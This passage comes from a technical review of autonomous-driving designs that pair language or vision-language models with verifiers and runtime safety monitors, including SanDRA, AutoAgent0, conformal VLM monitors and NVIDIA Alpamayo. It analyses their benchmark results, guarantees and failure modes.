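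| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 83.3 / 73.3 / 83.3 | 114.4 / 93.7 / 98.7 | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100 / 96.7 / 100 | 84.4 / 68.4 / 72.5 | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1 |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100 / 100 / 100 | 113.6 / 88.6 / 86.4 | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85.6 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8 |

SanDRA did worse than DiLu in the easiest setting when it used the most likely prediction and no traffic rules. This version assumed that other vehicles would hold their speed, so its verifier could approve an action that became dangerous when a car ahead braked. By the time the next check failed, there might be no safe action left, and the fail-safe braking could come too late.

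Adding the traffic rules almost eliminated these collisions, even though the prediction was still optimistic. The safe-distance rule allows for sudden braking by the car ahead, so it covers much of what the prediction leaves out. Set-based prediction, which also allows for sudden braking, prevented all collisions without the rules.

The team ran each of ten random seeds three times in each setting. Runs from the same seed start with the same traffic gaps and speeds, so the 30 runs provide less evidence than 30 independent runs would. In the easiest setting, DiLu succeeded in 28 runs and the weakest version of SanDRA in 25, a difference that one difficult seed could explain. DiLu's average of 27.7 collision-free steps in this setting is also inconsistent with only two failures, because the average would be at least 28 even if both failed runs had no collision-free steps.

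SanDRA's advantage over DiLu in the denser four-lane traffic is more convincing. DiLu crashed in 14 runs there, from at least five of the ten seeds, and SanDRA with set-based prediction crashed in none. If the two were equally safe and their results differed on five or more seeds, the chance of DiLu doing worse on all of those seeds would be at most about 1 in 32.

SanDRA had no collisions in any setting. For each setting, this is compatible with a collision rate of up to 9.5% per six-second run if all 30 runs are independent, or up to 26% if the repetitions add no independent information.

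### The cost of caution

With set-based prediction, there were no collisions even without the traffic rules. Adding the rules raised the share of fail-safe steps to about a quarter and shortened the average distance by 16 to 25%. In the easiest setting, the car's average speed fell from 18.9 to 14.3 m/s.

Adding traffic rules to the verifier made the car obey them more often. In the easiest setting, it kept the safe distance for an average of 28.4 of 30 steps, compared with 25.0 without the rules and 15.7 for DiLu. It also broke the rule against unjustified abrupt braking less often. Without the rules in the verifier, SanDRA with set-based prediction broke that rule in about half of all steps. Some of the improvement in braking may come from defining fail-safe braking as justified.

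Lin and colleagues attribute most of the extra braking to the starting positions, because the car first had to build up a safe distance. A quarter of a six-second run is 1.5 seconds, so if the car brakes only at the start, braking would take up a much smaller share of a longer trip. But in dense traffic, other drivers may keep moving into the gap and force the car to brake again. The six-second runs are too short to show which of these would happen.

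In the simulation, a standard car-following formula controlled the cars behind, so the tests did not cover the risk of a distracted driver running into the braking car.

### What the language model adds

GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to rank three pairs, and Qwen3, a small local model, took 0.67 seconds. Verification took 0.033 seconds on average. Both models were too slow for the simulation's five decisions per second, but the simulation waits for each answer.

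Lin and colleagues timed a version that checked all twelve pairs in random order without a language model. Checking all twelve took longer than checking the model's three suggestions but less time than querying either model. If one pair takes 0.033 seconds to check, twelve would take 0.4 seconds. The language model therefore saves no time and cannot make the check stricter, so it can only help by choosing better among the actions that pass.

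The evidence for that contribution is thin. In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three driving styles. Checking all twelve pairs would find a passing action at least as often. In scenes where the driver stayed in lane, the first suggestion matched the driver's recorded action about 40% of the time, averaged over the team's tests, while always answering "keep speed, follow lane" would have matched well over half the time. After fine-tuning on motorway recordings, both models did much better, and their first suggestion passed the check more than 99% of the time. That result supports training on driving data more than it supports relying on the general knowledge that led designers to use language models.

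Software could also choose an action without the language model, just as it could choose among the three lanes in Wang and colleagues' design. On the simulated motorway, where "stop" was not available, it could check the nine remaining action pairs and take the fastest one that passed. Lin and colleagues do not report testing this. Online reachability analysis can also be used with other kinds of planner, and Wang and Althoff combined it with one trained by reinforcement learning.

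Passengers' requests give the language model a clearer role, but the results were mixed. Telling GPT-4o to drive cautiously increased the share of its first suggestions that passed the verifier. At the junction, however, the request to drive faster led to two suggestions that the verifier rejected, and the car stopped once the traffic rules applied.

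## AutoAgent0: a language model called only when the normal plan is rejected

*AutoAgent0* (2026), by researchers at UCLA and three other universities, leaves normal driving to a learned planner that contains no language model, whereas SanDRA waits for its language model before every decision. A rule-based verifier scores each trajectory the planner proposes. If the verifier rejects all of them, and only then, the software calls Claude Opus 5, a vision-language model from Anthropic, to choose a recovery manoeuvre such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The verifier has to check this fallback too because, unlike in the usual Simplex pattern, a language model helps to choose it.

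### The score a trajectory needs

In the main tests the planner is SparseDriveV2, which uses six cameras and passes on its 30 best trajectories, each four seconds long. A separate detector lists the surrounding vehicles, people and obstacles. The team adapted it from another driving network, BridgeDrive, and gave it its own camera, two lidars and four radars. For each trajectory, the verifier computes

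$$S=N\cdot D\cdot P\cdot\frac{5T+5E+2L}{12}.$$

- N is 0 if the verifier predicts a collision within 1.5 seconds, or within 3 seconds for pedestrians, and otherwise 1. If the car needs longer than that to stop, the check covers the stopping time plus half a second.
- D is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- T is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, judged by looking up to one second further ahead along the plan. P is 0 if the reason is a pedestrian.
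- E is the progress along the route compared with driving at 5 m/s, capped at 1.
- L is 0 if the trajectory ends more than 1.5 metres from the centre of a lane.

A trajectory passes if it scores at least 0.43, fits the route and is not stopped by further guards, such as one for a persistent blockage. The threshold is just above 5/12, the highest possible score when two of the three terms in the fraction are zero, so a trajectory can pass with at most one term at zero. For example, a trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test against another vehicle, such as a lorry, has T = 0. If everything else is in order, it still passes when (5E + 2)/12 is at least 0.43, which requires an average speed of about 3.2 m/s or more.

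### One recovery, step by step

In one of the team's examples, another vehicle blocks the way, and the verifier rejects every trajectory from the planner. The software then sends Opus 5 an earlier and a current front-camera image, the route instruction and a list of available manoeuvres. The list leaves out any of the library's fifteen manoeuvres that make no sense at the moment, such as a swerve below 1 m/s. Opus 5 describes the blockage in a sentence, names a direction of escape and returns up to five manoeuvres with probabilities.

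Opus 5 chooses to pass on the right. The software then draws the numbers for the manoeuvre from fixed ranges. For a bypass that borrows the next lane, the length is 3 to 20 metres, the sideways shift is 0.4 to 4 metres and the speed is 6 to 18 m/s. Each set of numbers gives one trajectory. The verifier scores all the trajectories, and the controller drives the best one that passes. If none passes, Opus 5 receives the reasons for the rejections and must choose a different type of manoeuvre. The main tests allow at most three calls to Opus 5 per recovery.

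The first attempts, forwards and to the side, did not get the car past the obstacle. Opus 5 chose to reverse and then tried the right-hand bypass again. With more room, the bypass worked, and the car finished the route without a collision. A search that maximised the score would have struggled to find this sequence, because reversing earns no more credit for progress than standing still. But Opus 5 sees only what is in front of the car, so any check for a cyclist behind the car depends on the detector's lidar and radar.

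While the car carries out a manoeuvre, simpler guards check for new hazards and stalled progress. Afterwards the planner tries again. If no plan passes, the car brakes.

### Results on Fail2Drive and NavSafe-∞

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how planners cope with situations missing from their training. It uses 100 pairs of short routes built in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as hay bales across the road or a crocodile in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. The routes are solvable, since a rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of them.

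The four best learned planners, including one with lidar, scored zero when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall was printed with a photograph of a road. SimLingo, a vision-language model, hit pedestrians walking in its lane in 87% of cases and often hallucinated a car or cyclist to follow. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language and images does not by itself make a planner generalise, which supports keeping such a model out of normal driving.

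NavSafe-∞ looks more realistic. Its 280 photorealistic scenarios come from recorded drives and cover 28 categories of safety-relevant events. *AutoAgent0* and *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) both used them.

The table gives results first without AutoAgent0, then with it. The driving score multiplies the completed share of the task by penalties for infractions. Success requires finishing without a collision or other serious infraction.

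| Benchmark and planner | Driving score | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, familiar routes: UniAD | 47.5 / 68.4 | 36.3 / 69.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 70.0 / 80.7 | 74.0 / 85.7 |
| BridgeDrive | 91.6 / 91.7 | 95.0 / 95.3 |
| Fail2Drive, altered routes: UniAD | 44.0 / 69.2 | 27.6 / 69.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 62.9 / 79.2 | 52.7 / 81.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 81.9 / 85.7 | 75.0 / 85.3 |
| NavSafe-∞: LTF | 53.0 / 74.8 | 27.7 / 60.5 |
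| DiffusionDrive | 44.8 / 70.9 | 21.0 / 52.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 65.3 / 77.7 | 48.8 / 63.6 |

The gains are large, but on Fail2Drive AutoAgent0 also added lidar, radar and a second detector to UniAD and SparseDriveV2, which use only cameras on their own. BridgeDrive alone succeeded on 85.0% of all Fail2Drive routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 (83.4%), so a team with these sensors could have done just as well by using BridgeDrive alone. The fairest test of the runtime is therefore to compare BridgeDrive with and without it. Nearly all of the gain in that comparison came on the altered routes, where the success rate rose by about ten percentage points.

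For the Fail2Drive tests, the team trained two additional modules for the detector, one for pedestrians and one for static obstacles, on about 4,350 labelled frames from CARLA. It did not measure how much they contributed. On NavSafe-∞, the detector ran without them, so the improvement there does not depend on that training. That improvement came with a drop in comfort, from between 93 and 98 to between 72 and 79.

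### What the verifier and Opus 5 each contribute

The team added AutoAgent0's parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and tested each version on Fail2Drive. Until the last part was added, the car braked when no trajectory passed the check.

| Version | Success (%) | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4 | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0 | 0.095 |
| With a corrected scene description as well | 74.0 | 0.050 |
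| With recovery by Opus 5 as well | 83.4 | 0.145 |
| Full system with the simulator's own object data | 90.3 | 0.110 |

Over the 200 routes, the verifier and the corrected scene description cut collisions from 89 to 10. Adding recovery produced about 19 more successful routes and 19 more collisions. Most of the safety therefore comes from rejecting trajectories and braking, while Opus 5 gets stationary cars moving again at some added risk of collision. Whether the extra successes justify that risk depends on how serious the collisions are, but the collision count does not distinguish scraping a barrier at walking pace to clear a blocked junction from hitting a pedestrian.

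A further test shows that the language model contributes something here, which was hard to establish for the designs in earlier sections. Choosing manoeuvres at random gave 73.0% success and 0.210 collisions per route. Letting Opus 5 choose them with default parameters gave 77.0% success and 0.125 collisions per route. Searching for better parameters and calling Opus 5 up to three times on the same input raised success only to 77.3%. Including the verifier's reasons for rejection in each new call raised it to 83.4%.

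The paper does not compare the language model with a program that tries all fifteen manoeuvres and carries out the one with the highest score. Checking a batch of trajectories took about 0.08 seconds, so fifteen batches would take about 1.2 seconds, a quarter of the time Opus 5 takes to give one answer.

The choice of model affected collisions more than success. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, matched Opus 5 on success, with 0.125 collisions per route. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model running locally, succeeded on 80.5% of routes but had 0.210 collisions per route, the same rate as random choice. In the blocked-road example, Qwen misjudged how the other vehicle was moving and which side had free space. It switched from creeping to swerving left and back to creeping, and the car hit something and ran out of time.

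Tight spaces remained difficult even with Opus 5. On routes where the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, in many cases it avoided a collision but then stopped permanently because no bypass fitted. On routes with irrelevant distractions, such as roadworks in the next lane, the driving score rose slightly but the success rate did not.

### The comparison with other runtime monitors

The team also tested six other monitors with SparseDriveV2, running each once on 160 of the Fail2Drive routes. One was AESOP, an earlier design in which a language model chooses a safe response after an anomaly alarm.

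| Runtime | Driving score | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| RSS | 69.5 | 55.6 |
| MPC, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8 |
| MPC, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Braking when the planner's scores are uncertain | 67.6 | 46.3 |
| AESOP, adapted | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8 |

All six alternatives lowered the success rate, but this does not show that they are less safe. A car that brakes for an obstacle and stays stopped counts as a failure, and the comparison does not report collisions separately.

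The rules also put the alternatives at a disadvantage, because their corrections took effect only if they scored higher than the planner's trajectory, and the score rewards progress. In a scene with animals crossing the road, RSS correctly called for braking, and a real RSS system would have braked. In the test, however, the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car kept going and later collided. AutoAgent0 could stop the car in the same scene even if stopping scored lower than the planner's trajectory. Still, the comparison does show that braking alone rarely gets a car past a blocked lane.

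### The simulator waits for the answer

In a test with 20 saved scenes, the median response time was 4.7 seconds for Opus 5, 4.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 seconds for Qwen. The simulator paused during these recovery calls, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results do not show that the system would protect a car during the same delay on a road.

Calls were far less frequent than the planner's 20 plans per simulated second, but they were not rare. On twelve routes that the team timed in detail, Opus 5 received 60 recovery requests in about ten minutes of simulated driving, or one every ten seconds. The median request took 4.2 seconds, so the total wait was roughly four minutes. These routes are deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should need fewer calls.

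A five-second delay does little harm when the car is already standing behind a parked lorry. At 10 m/s, however, the car would travel 47 metres before Opus 5 answered, so it would have to start braking at once and treat the answer as advice on how to get moving again. *AutoAgent0* lists independent low-level safety control and rules for outdated observations as requirements for real use.

### How much a pass guarantees

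AutoAgent0's score compares one trajectory with one forecast of the traffic, in which each vehicle keeps its current steering and acceleration. The score therefore cannot prove that an action is safe or unsafe, whereas SanDRA's check can prove that an action has no safe trajectory under its predictions.

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 10 m/s with a gap of 5 metres. In the forecast, the other car keeps the same speed, so the trajectory can get the maximum score. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 6.25 metres. The ego vehicle, braking at 4 m/s², needs 12.5 metres but has only 11.25, so it hits the other car even if it reacts instantly. The team used these braking rates for RSS, which would require a gap of almost 23 metres with the team's other settings.

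The score handles stationary obstacles better. The check covers the next three seconds, so at 10 m/s and with the same braking, it can reject a trajectory while the car still has room to stop. The map check is weaker. With SparseDriveV2, it tests only the end of the trajectory, so a path that clips a pavement and returns to the lane would pass.

A stricter threshold would close some of these gaps. In a test on 34 routes, raising it from 0.43 to 0.84, so that any single failed term leads to rejection, reduced collisions from two to zero but increased timeouts from two to 12. With so few routes, zero collisions is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 8.4% per route.

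The braking at the end of the chain is not checked and does not have to reach the threshold. The paper states that it lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory. Unlike SanDRA, which prepares its fail-safe plan in advance, AutoAgent0 starts braking only after everything else has failed, when there may no longer be enough room to stop.

### Errors that reach both the planner and the check

The verifier can only protect the car from objects in its scene description, and a vision-language model's output can change that description. When the detector and lidar results conflict about an object, an optional module sends the model a marked camera image. The model returns "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". If the result is recent and its confidence is high enough, the software adds the object to the verifier's list or removes it from the list.

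Suppose the lidar detects a pale trailer against a bright sky, and the model dismisses it as a false reading and removes it from the object list. If the verifier has also rejected the planner's trajectories for some other reason, the same model may then recommend creeping forward, and the verifier will miss the error because the trailer is no longer on the list. If the sensors later agree that the trailer is there, it returns to the list, but the car may already have moved. A safer rule would let the model add objects but never remove them, though the car would stop more often for objects that do not exist.

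This danger comes from the design and has not been shown to cause any particular collision. The paper's count of completed calls on the twelve timed routes includes recovery requests, stop-sign checks and checks on whether to take over, but none of these object reviews.

The argument for AutoAgent0 is that its detector is independent of the planner and catches what the planner misses, and the results support this. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared, and in one scene with the printed wall, SparseDriveV2 crashed without AutoAgent0 but stopped and waited with it. A photograph of a road can fool a camera but not the lidar's distance measurement. Lidar alone is not enough, though, because the lidar-equipped planner in the Fail2Drive study still drove into the wall.

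The check's independence also depends on which planner it is paired with. When BridgeDrive drives, the detector comes from the same network, so one blind spot can affect both the trajectory and its check, except where the two added modules help. Even with perfect object data from the simulator, 22 of the 29 collisions remained, so most of them must have causes other than poor detection, such as wrong forecasts or risks that the score allows.

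### Safe now, but can the trip still succeed?

All these checks concern the next few seconds. The paper counts a recovery as successful once the planner has driven normally for five seconds, so a car can recover from one obstacle and then get stuck behind the next. GPT-6 Astra had a higher recovery rate than Opus 5 (71.0% against 67.4%), but both completed the same share of routes.

The mission monitor of Tsai and Hariri addresses this longer view. They describe a trip by its required checkpoints, its destination, the zones the car must not enter and the remaining fuel or time budget. The monitor accepts a command only if, over H simulated steps,

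$$(\hat x_{t+k},\hat z_{t+k})\in S_p\cap S_m\quad\text{for }k=1,\dots,H.$$

Here x is the state of the vehicle and z is its progress through the mission. S_p contains the states that are safe from collisions, and S_m contains those from which the car can still complete the mission. A command to stay in the left lane may avoid collisions but still fail this test because the car would miss its exit.

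Looking further ahead led to fewer interventions. When the lookahead increased from one step to four, the share of missions the car completed rose from 52% to 72%, and its use of the fallback fell from about 17 times per run to about five, because the monitor stopped bad commands while they were still easy to correct. Looking more than four steps ahead brought almost no further gain.

The approach also worked with a learned planner. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning completed 28% of 36 faulty missions on its own, 25% with a monitor that checked only for collisions, and 75% with the mission monitor. Tsai and Hariri did not test a language model, and their monitor received the checkpoints and forbidden zones as data. A car would have to read a road-closure sign correctly before such a check could help.

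The fallback had already taken over in all 30 missions that the main version failed, and 24 of those missions involved a violation of the collision or road-margin limits. It only follows the lane and slows down, so it cannot return the car to a missed checkpoint. AutoAgent0's library includes a three-point turn, but its verifier does not calculate whether the car can still finish the trip afterwards.

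## A vision-language model as the safety monitor

AutoAgent0's rule-based verifier depends on the accuracy of its object list and traffic forecast. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang et al., 2026) uses a VLM to judge the planner's trajectory directly from the camera image, without an object list or a forecast. VLMs do this badly when simply asked, so the monitor also uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of collisions. That bound depends on how closely the road resembles the data used to set the threshold.

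### From an image to a safety score

The software draws the planned trajectory on the front-camera image, with a mark for every half second, and asks the VLM whether the trajectory is safe. A trajectory counts as unsafe if the car would hit something while following it for 2.5 seconds without replanning.

The obvious score is the probability that the VLM gives to the answer "unsafe". Marques and colleagues found that this number may leave out safety information that the model has computed internally. They therefore take the model's hidden state e, the list of numbers it holds just before it answers, and train a small classifier on it, called a linear probe:

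$$p(x)=\sigma(w^{\top}e(x)+b).$$

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and a higher p means the trajectory looks more dangerous. The team fitted w and b to 19,528 labelled frames and left the VLM unchanged.

*AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) also predicts collision risk from a hidden state, but takes that state from the driving model that proposed the trajectories. This saves running another large model. However, if the driving model has missed a pedestrian, its hidden state may not represent that pedestrian. A separate VLM is more likely to detect the error.

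### Setting the alarm with 99 collisions

Suppose a developer has 99 cases in which the planned trajectory led to a collision, and accepts a miss rate of 5%. The software computes p for each case, sorts the cases from the lowest p (the safest-looking) to the highest, and uses the fifth value as the threshold. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever p is at or above that threshold.

A new collision case from the same distribution brings the total to 100 cases and is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it looks safer than the fifth calibration case, which puts it in one of the first five places. The probability of that is 5%. This holds even if the score is inaccurate, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely.

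With n collision cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

$$k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor.$$

If k is zero, the monitor can meet the guarantee only by always raising an alarm. A useful guarantee therefore requires at least 1/α − 1 collision cases, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million.

The monitor's miss rate does not have to be as low as one in a million, because it applies only to trajectories that would cause a collision. If the planner proposes one such trajectory every 10,000 km and the monitor misses 5% of them, a collision would occur every 200,000 km on average, provided that the fail-safe manoeuvre works every time the monitor raises an alarm.

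The method also worked with few calibration cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tested a driver-warning system on recorded drives, using a conventional forecast of the distance to other road users as the score. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the system stayed within the permitted miss rate and raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases on the nuScenes recordings. In a separate test with a robot gripper, they replaced the score with random numbers. Calibration still kept the miss rate within the permitted limit, but the system raised an alarm in 90 to 95% of safe cases. The number of false alarms at a given miss rate therefore depends on the quality of the score.

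The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 19 cases, the threshold is the score of the safest-looking one. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of the 19 comes from the safest-looking tenth of all collisions, in which case the monitor misses more than 10% of collisions. To be 95% confident that a threshold set this way misses fewer than 5%, the developer needs 59 cases, the same number the formula for clean records gives.

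### What "localized" adds

A VLM may recognise an imminent collision with a large lorry more easily than one with a small or distant obstacle. Marques and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold for each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration cases.

Their software first compresses each hidden state to a point on a plane, placing similar inputs close together. It measures the distance d from the current scene to each calibration case and weights the case by exp(−d/h). The team set h to 0.4 times the median distance, so a case at the median distance counts about 8% as much as one at the same point as the current scene. For a permitted miss rate of 10%, the local threshold is the score below which 10% of the total weight lies.

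The ranking argument no longer applies, because the cases do not count equally. To restore the guarantee, the team set aside another 5,606 frames, 856 of them unsafe. The software measures how far each unsafe frame's score is from its local threshold, then shifts all the local thresholds by the same amount so that about 10% of these frames score below theirs. The restored guarantee holds only as an average over all collisions. Marques and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee a miss rate for each individual input from finite data without further assumptions.

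### Results in unfamiliar scenarios

The team collected 40,455 frames from 90 drives by the SimLingo planner in the CARLA simulator. The drives covered 30 Fail2Drive scenarios, each with a vehicle ahead braking hard, pedestrians on the road, or a wall across it. The test used 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from scenarios not used for calibration. The permitted miss rate was 10%. Each cell below gives the result with Qwen3-VL-8B, then with Cosmos-Reason2-8B.

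| Monitor | Unsafe frames caught (%) | False alarms on safe frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM's direct answer | 4.6 / 39.1 | 0.3 / 1.9 |
| VLM's own probability, cautious rule | 20.1 / 78.1 | 2.1 / 37.3 |
| Full method | 89.6 / 88.4 | 51.8 / 44.5 |
| Without localization | 77.5 / 80.5 | 27.7 / 30.4 |
| Without the probe | 99.2 / 99.6 | 95.6 / 99.0 |
| One correction for safe and unsafe frames | 70.9 / 66.7 | 15.4 / 11.9 |

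The full method missed 10.4% of unsafe frames with Qwen and 11.6% with Cosmos, close to the target and far better than the direct answers. But it raised false alarms on about half of the safe frames. If the planner issues ten trajectories a second, that means four or five false alarms per second of safe driving, so a car that braked for each one would hardly move.

In this test, 16% of frames were unsafe and about one alarm in four was justified. If only one trajectory in 10,000 led to a collision, about one alarm in 5,000 would be justified. A developer could make the car wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but this would use up part of the 2.5 seconds and could raise the miss rate.

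Part of the improvement from localization comes from raising more alarms. If the Qwen version without localization also raised an alarm at random on a third of the frames it would otherwise pass, it would have the same false-alarm rate as the full method and catch 85.0% of unsafe frames. At the same false-alarm rate, localization therefore added at most 4.6 percentage points with Qwen, and about four with Cosmos by the same calculation.

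The last row shows why the unsafe frames need their own correction. The correction set had more than five times as many safe frames as unsafe ones, so a monitor that classified 95% of the safe frames correctly but only 62% of the unsafe ones would still classify about 90% of all frames correctly.

It is unclear how much the VLM's general knowledge contributes. The team trained the probe on thousands of labelled frames and did not compare it with a similar probe on an ordinary image network or with a monitor based on forecasts.

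### When the road differs from the calibration data

The version without localization caught 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe frames. It would have caught about 90% if the test scenarios had matched the calibration data, so its miss rate was about twice the permitted one. The test and calibration data shared the same simulator, planner and three types of scenario, and a real road would differ much more from the calibration data. Localization brought the miss rate back to nearly 10% here, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so elsewhere. Marques and colleagues also report that their results are sensitive to the settings for the projection and the weights.

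Their frames are not independent either, because consecutive images from one drive are almost identical. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking one trajectory from each recorded scene. If each of the 30 CARLA scenarios counted as one case and all were used for calibration, the smallest miss rate the method could guarantee would be 1/31, or 3.2%.

Changing the planner can also invalidate the threshold, because a new version may cause kinds of collision that the old one never did. The developer would then need new collision cases, which few can collect on real roads. Simulated collisions are easier to obtain but may not follow the same distribution as real ones. Luo and colleagues point out that a change in how often danger occurs does not invalidate the threshold, which depends only on the unsafe cases.

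The guarantee also weakens when the monitor chooses among many trajectories, because a bound on the probability of missing a collision in one trajectory does not apply to the best-looking of many. Suppose a planner proposes 30 trajectories, as in AutoAgent0, and all of them would end in a collision. If the monitor misses each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Misses in the same scene are probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

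Correlated misses are a problem for a company with a large fleet, even if the average miss rate over a year stays within the bound. Low sun on one evening, for example, could cause misses in hundreds of cars running the same monitor.

### How an average can hide one bad type of scene

Suppose 90% of collisions involve other vehicles and the monitor catches all of them, while 10% involve pedestrians and it misses half. Its average miss rate is the guaranteed 5%, even though it is unreliable for pedestrians.

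*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in a monitor without conformal calibration. The VLM watches the start of a video clip, decides whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and compares this with what the car did. In one version of the test, it caught 76% of the wrong actions overall. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose. It was therefore weaker on the more dangerous errors than the average suggests. All the clips were computer-generated. The monitor took a median of 47 seconds per clip, which is too slow to protect the car during a drive, though it could be used to review the drive afterwards.

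Marques and colleagues do not report separate results for braking vehicles, pedestrians and walls. Results for walls would be especially informative because their monitor receives only the front-camera image, so a printed photograph of a road could fool it, as it fooled the planners in the Fail2Drive study.

A developer can calibrate each type of scene separately. At a miss rate of 5%, the developer would need at least 19 collisions for each type, or 380 for twenty types. The car would also have to recognise the type correctly while driving, and a type that nobody foresaw would have no threshold of its own.

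### Monitors and judges without calibration

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes a VLM that checks the scene once or twice a second and hands over to a fail-safe system when it detects a hazard. On clips from the British hazard-perception test, the VLM answered in about half a second and caught 77% of hazards, but it also raised an alarm in 47% of normal cases. These rates are similar to those of the calibrated monitor, but the design doesn't guarantee any limit on the rate of missed hazards.

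When Runwal and colleagues compressed the model's parameters to four bits, the model caught only 11% of hazards, but its overall accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because it raised fewer false alarms. Calibrating the compressed model would have exposed the problem, since the threshold would have had to fall sharply to keep misses within the bound. The researchers say their monitor needs a calibrated threshold and must not be the only safety layer.

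In other designs, one language model judges another. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for simulation, one model drives and a second reviews each plan, giving reasons when it rejects one. A missed error there spoils a simulated scenario and endangers nobody. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a safety agent priority over the planning agent. This settles disagreements, but it does not limit how often the safety agent overlooks a danger. In *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), a driving model criticises and refines its own rough trajectory, so a single misreading of the scene can affect both the plan and the criticism. (Monitors that compare a model's reasoning with its trajectory, as in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), belong to a later section.)

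*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 99.74% agreement with human graders when a language model graded written answers about driving safety. Judging trajectories is harder. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to choose the better of two trajectories in ambiguous scenes. It agreed with human preference in 76% of cases, and one of the researchers had labelled the whole test set. Neither figure measures the share of collisions that a judge would miss on the road.

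A developer could calibrate any of these judges on collision cases if the judge returned a graded score, but one that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust. When Qwen answered directly, it missed 95% of unsafe frames. To reduce that to 10%, the monitor would have to raise alarms at random on about nine in ten of the frames Qwen called safe.

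## NVIDIA Alpamayo: a reasoning model that outputs the trajectory

Alpamayo, a family of open vision-language-action models from NVIDIA, computes a trajectory and writes a short reason for it, whereas a monitor can only accept or reject trajectories that another model has computed. No menu of manoeuvres or MPC problem limits what Alpamayo can propose, so a car that followed it would depend on a later check for safety. NVIDIA describes such a check for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car. However, the published Alpamayo models do not run in that car, and announcements often fail to distinguish them from the software that does.

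### From camera images to a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model, describes two connected networks. The larger is Cosmos-Reason, a VLM trained on questions about the physical world. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence or two, for example that the car is moving right to keep clear of construction barriers. The smaller network, the action expert, then generates a path of 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds.

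The action expert receives the numbers that the VLM computes internally for the images, the motion and the reasoning, rather than the reasoning sentence as text. The path can therefore depend on the stated reason, but also directly on the images. The next section covers how well the path and the stated reason agree.

For each tenth of a second, the action expert outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. Fixed equations turn these into speed v and heading θ, and from there into positions:

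$$v_{i+1}=v_i+a_i\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{i+1}=\theta_i+\kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t+\tfrac12\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2.$$

Like the bicycle model, these equations do not allow the car to slide sideways, but they do not limit how sharply it can turn at speed. A bend requires a sideways acceleration of v²κ, so following a path with a 50-metre radius at 25 m/s would need 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

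The action expert starts from random numbers and moves them towards a plausible set of controls in five to ten steps. NVIDIA calls this generator diffusion-based, after the method behind many image generators, and the variant it uses is flow matching. In training, the software mixes a human driver's controls with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the controls. If the driver braked at 2 m/s², an acceleration of −2, and the noise was +1, the direction is −3, and ten steps of −0.3 lead from +1 to −2. Different random starts can lead to different paths, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

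With this flow-matching generator, 97% of the model's trajectories stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44% when a model of the same size wrote its trajectory as a series of tokens. The generator also raised the score for driving without at-fault incidents in simulation from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34.

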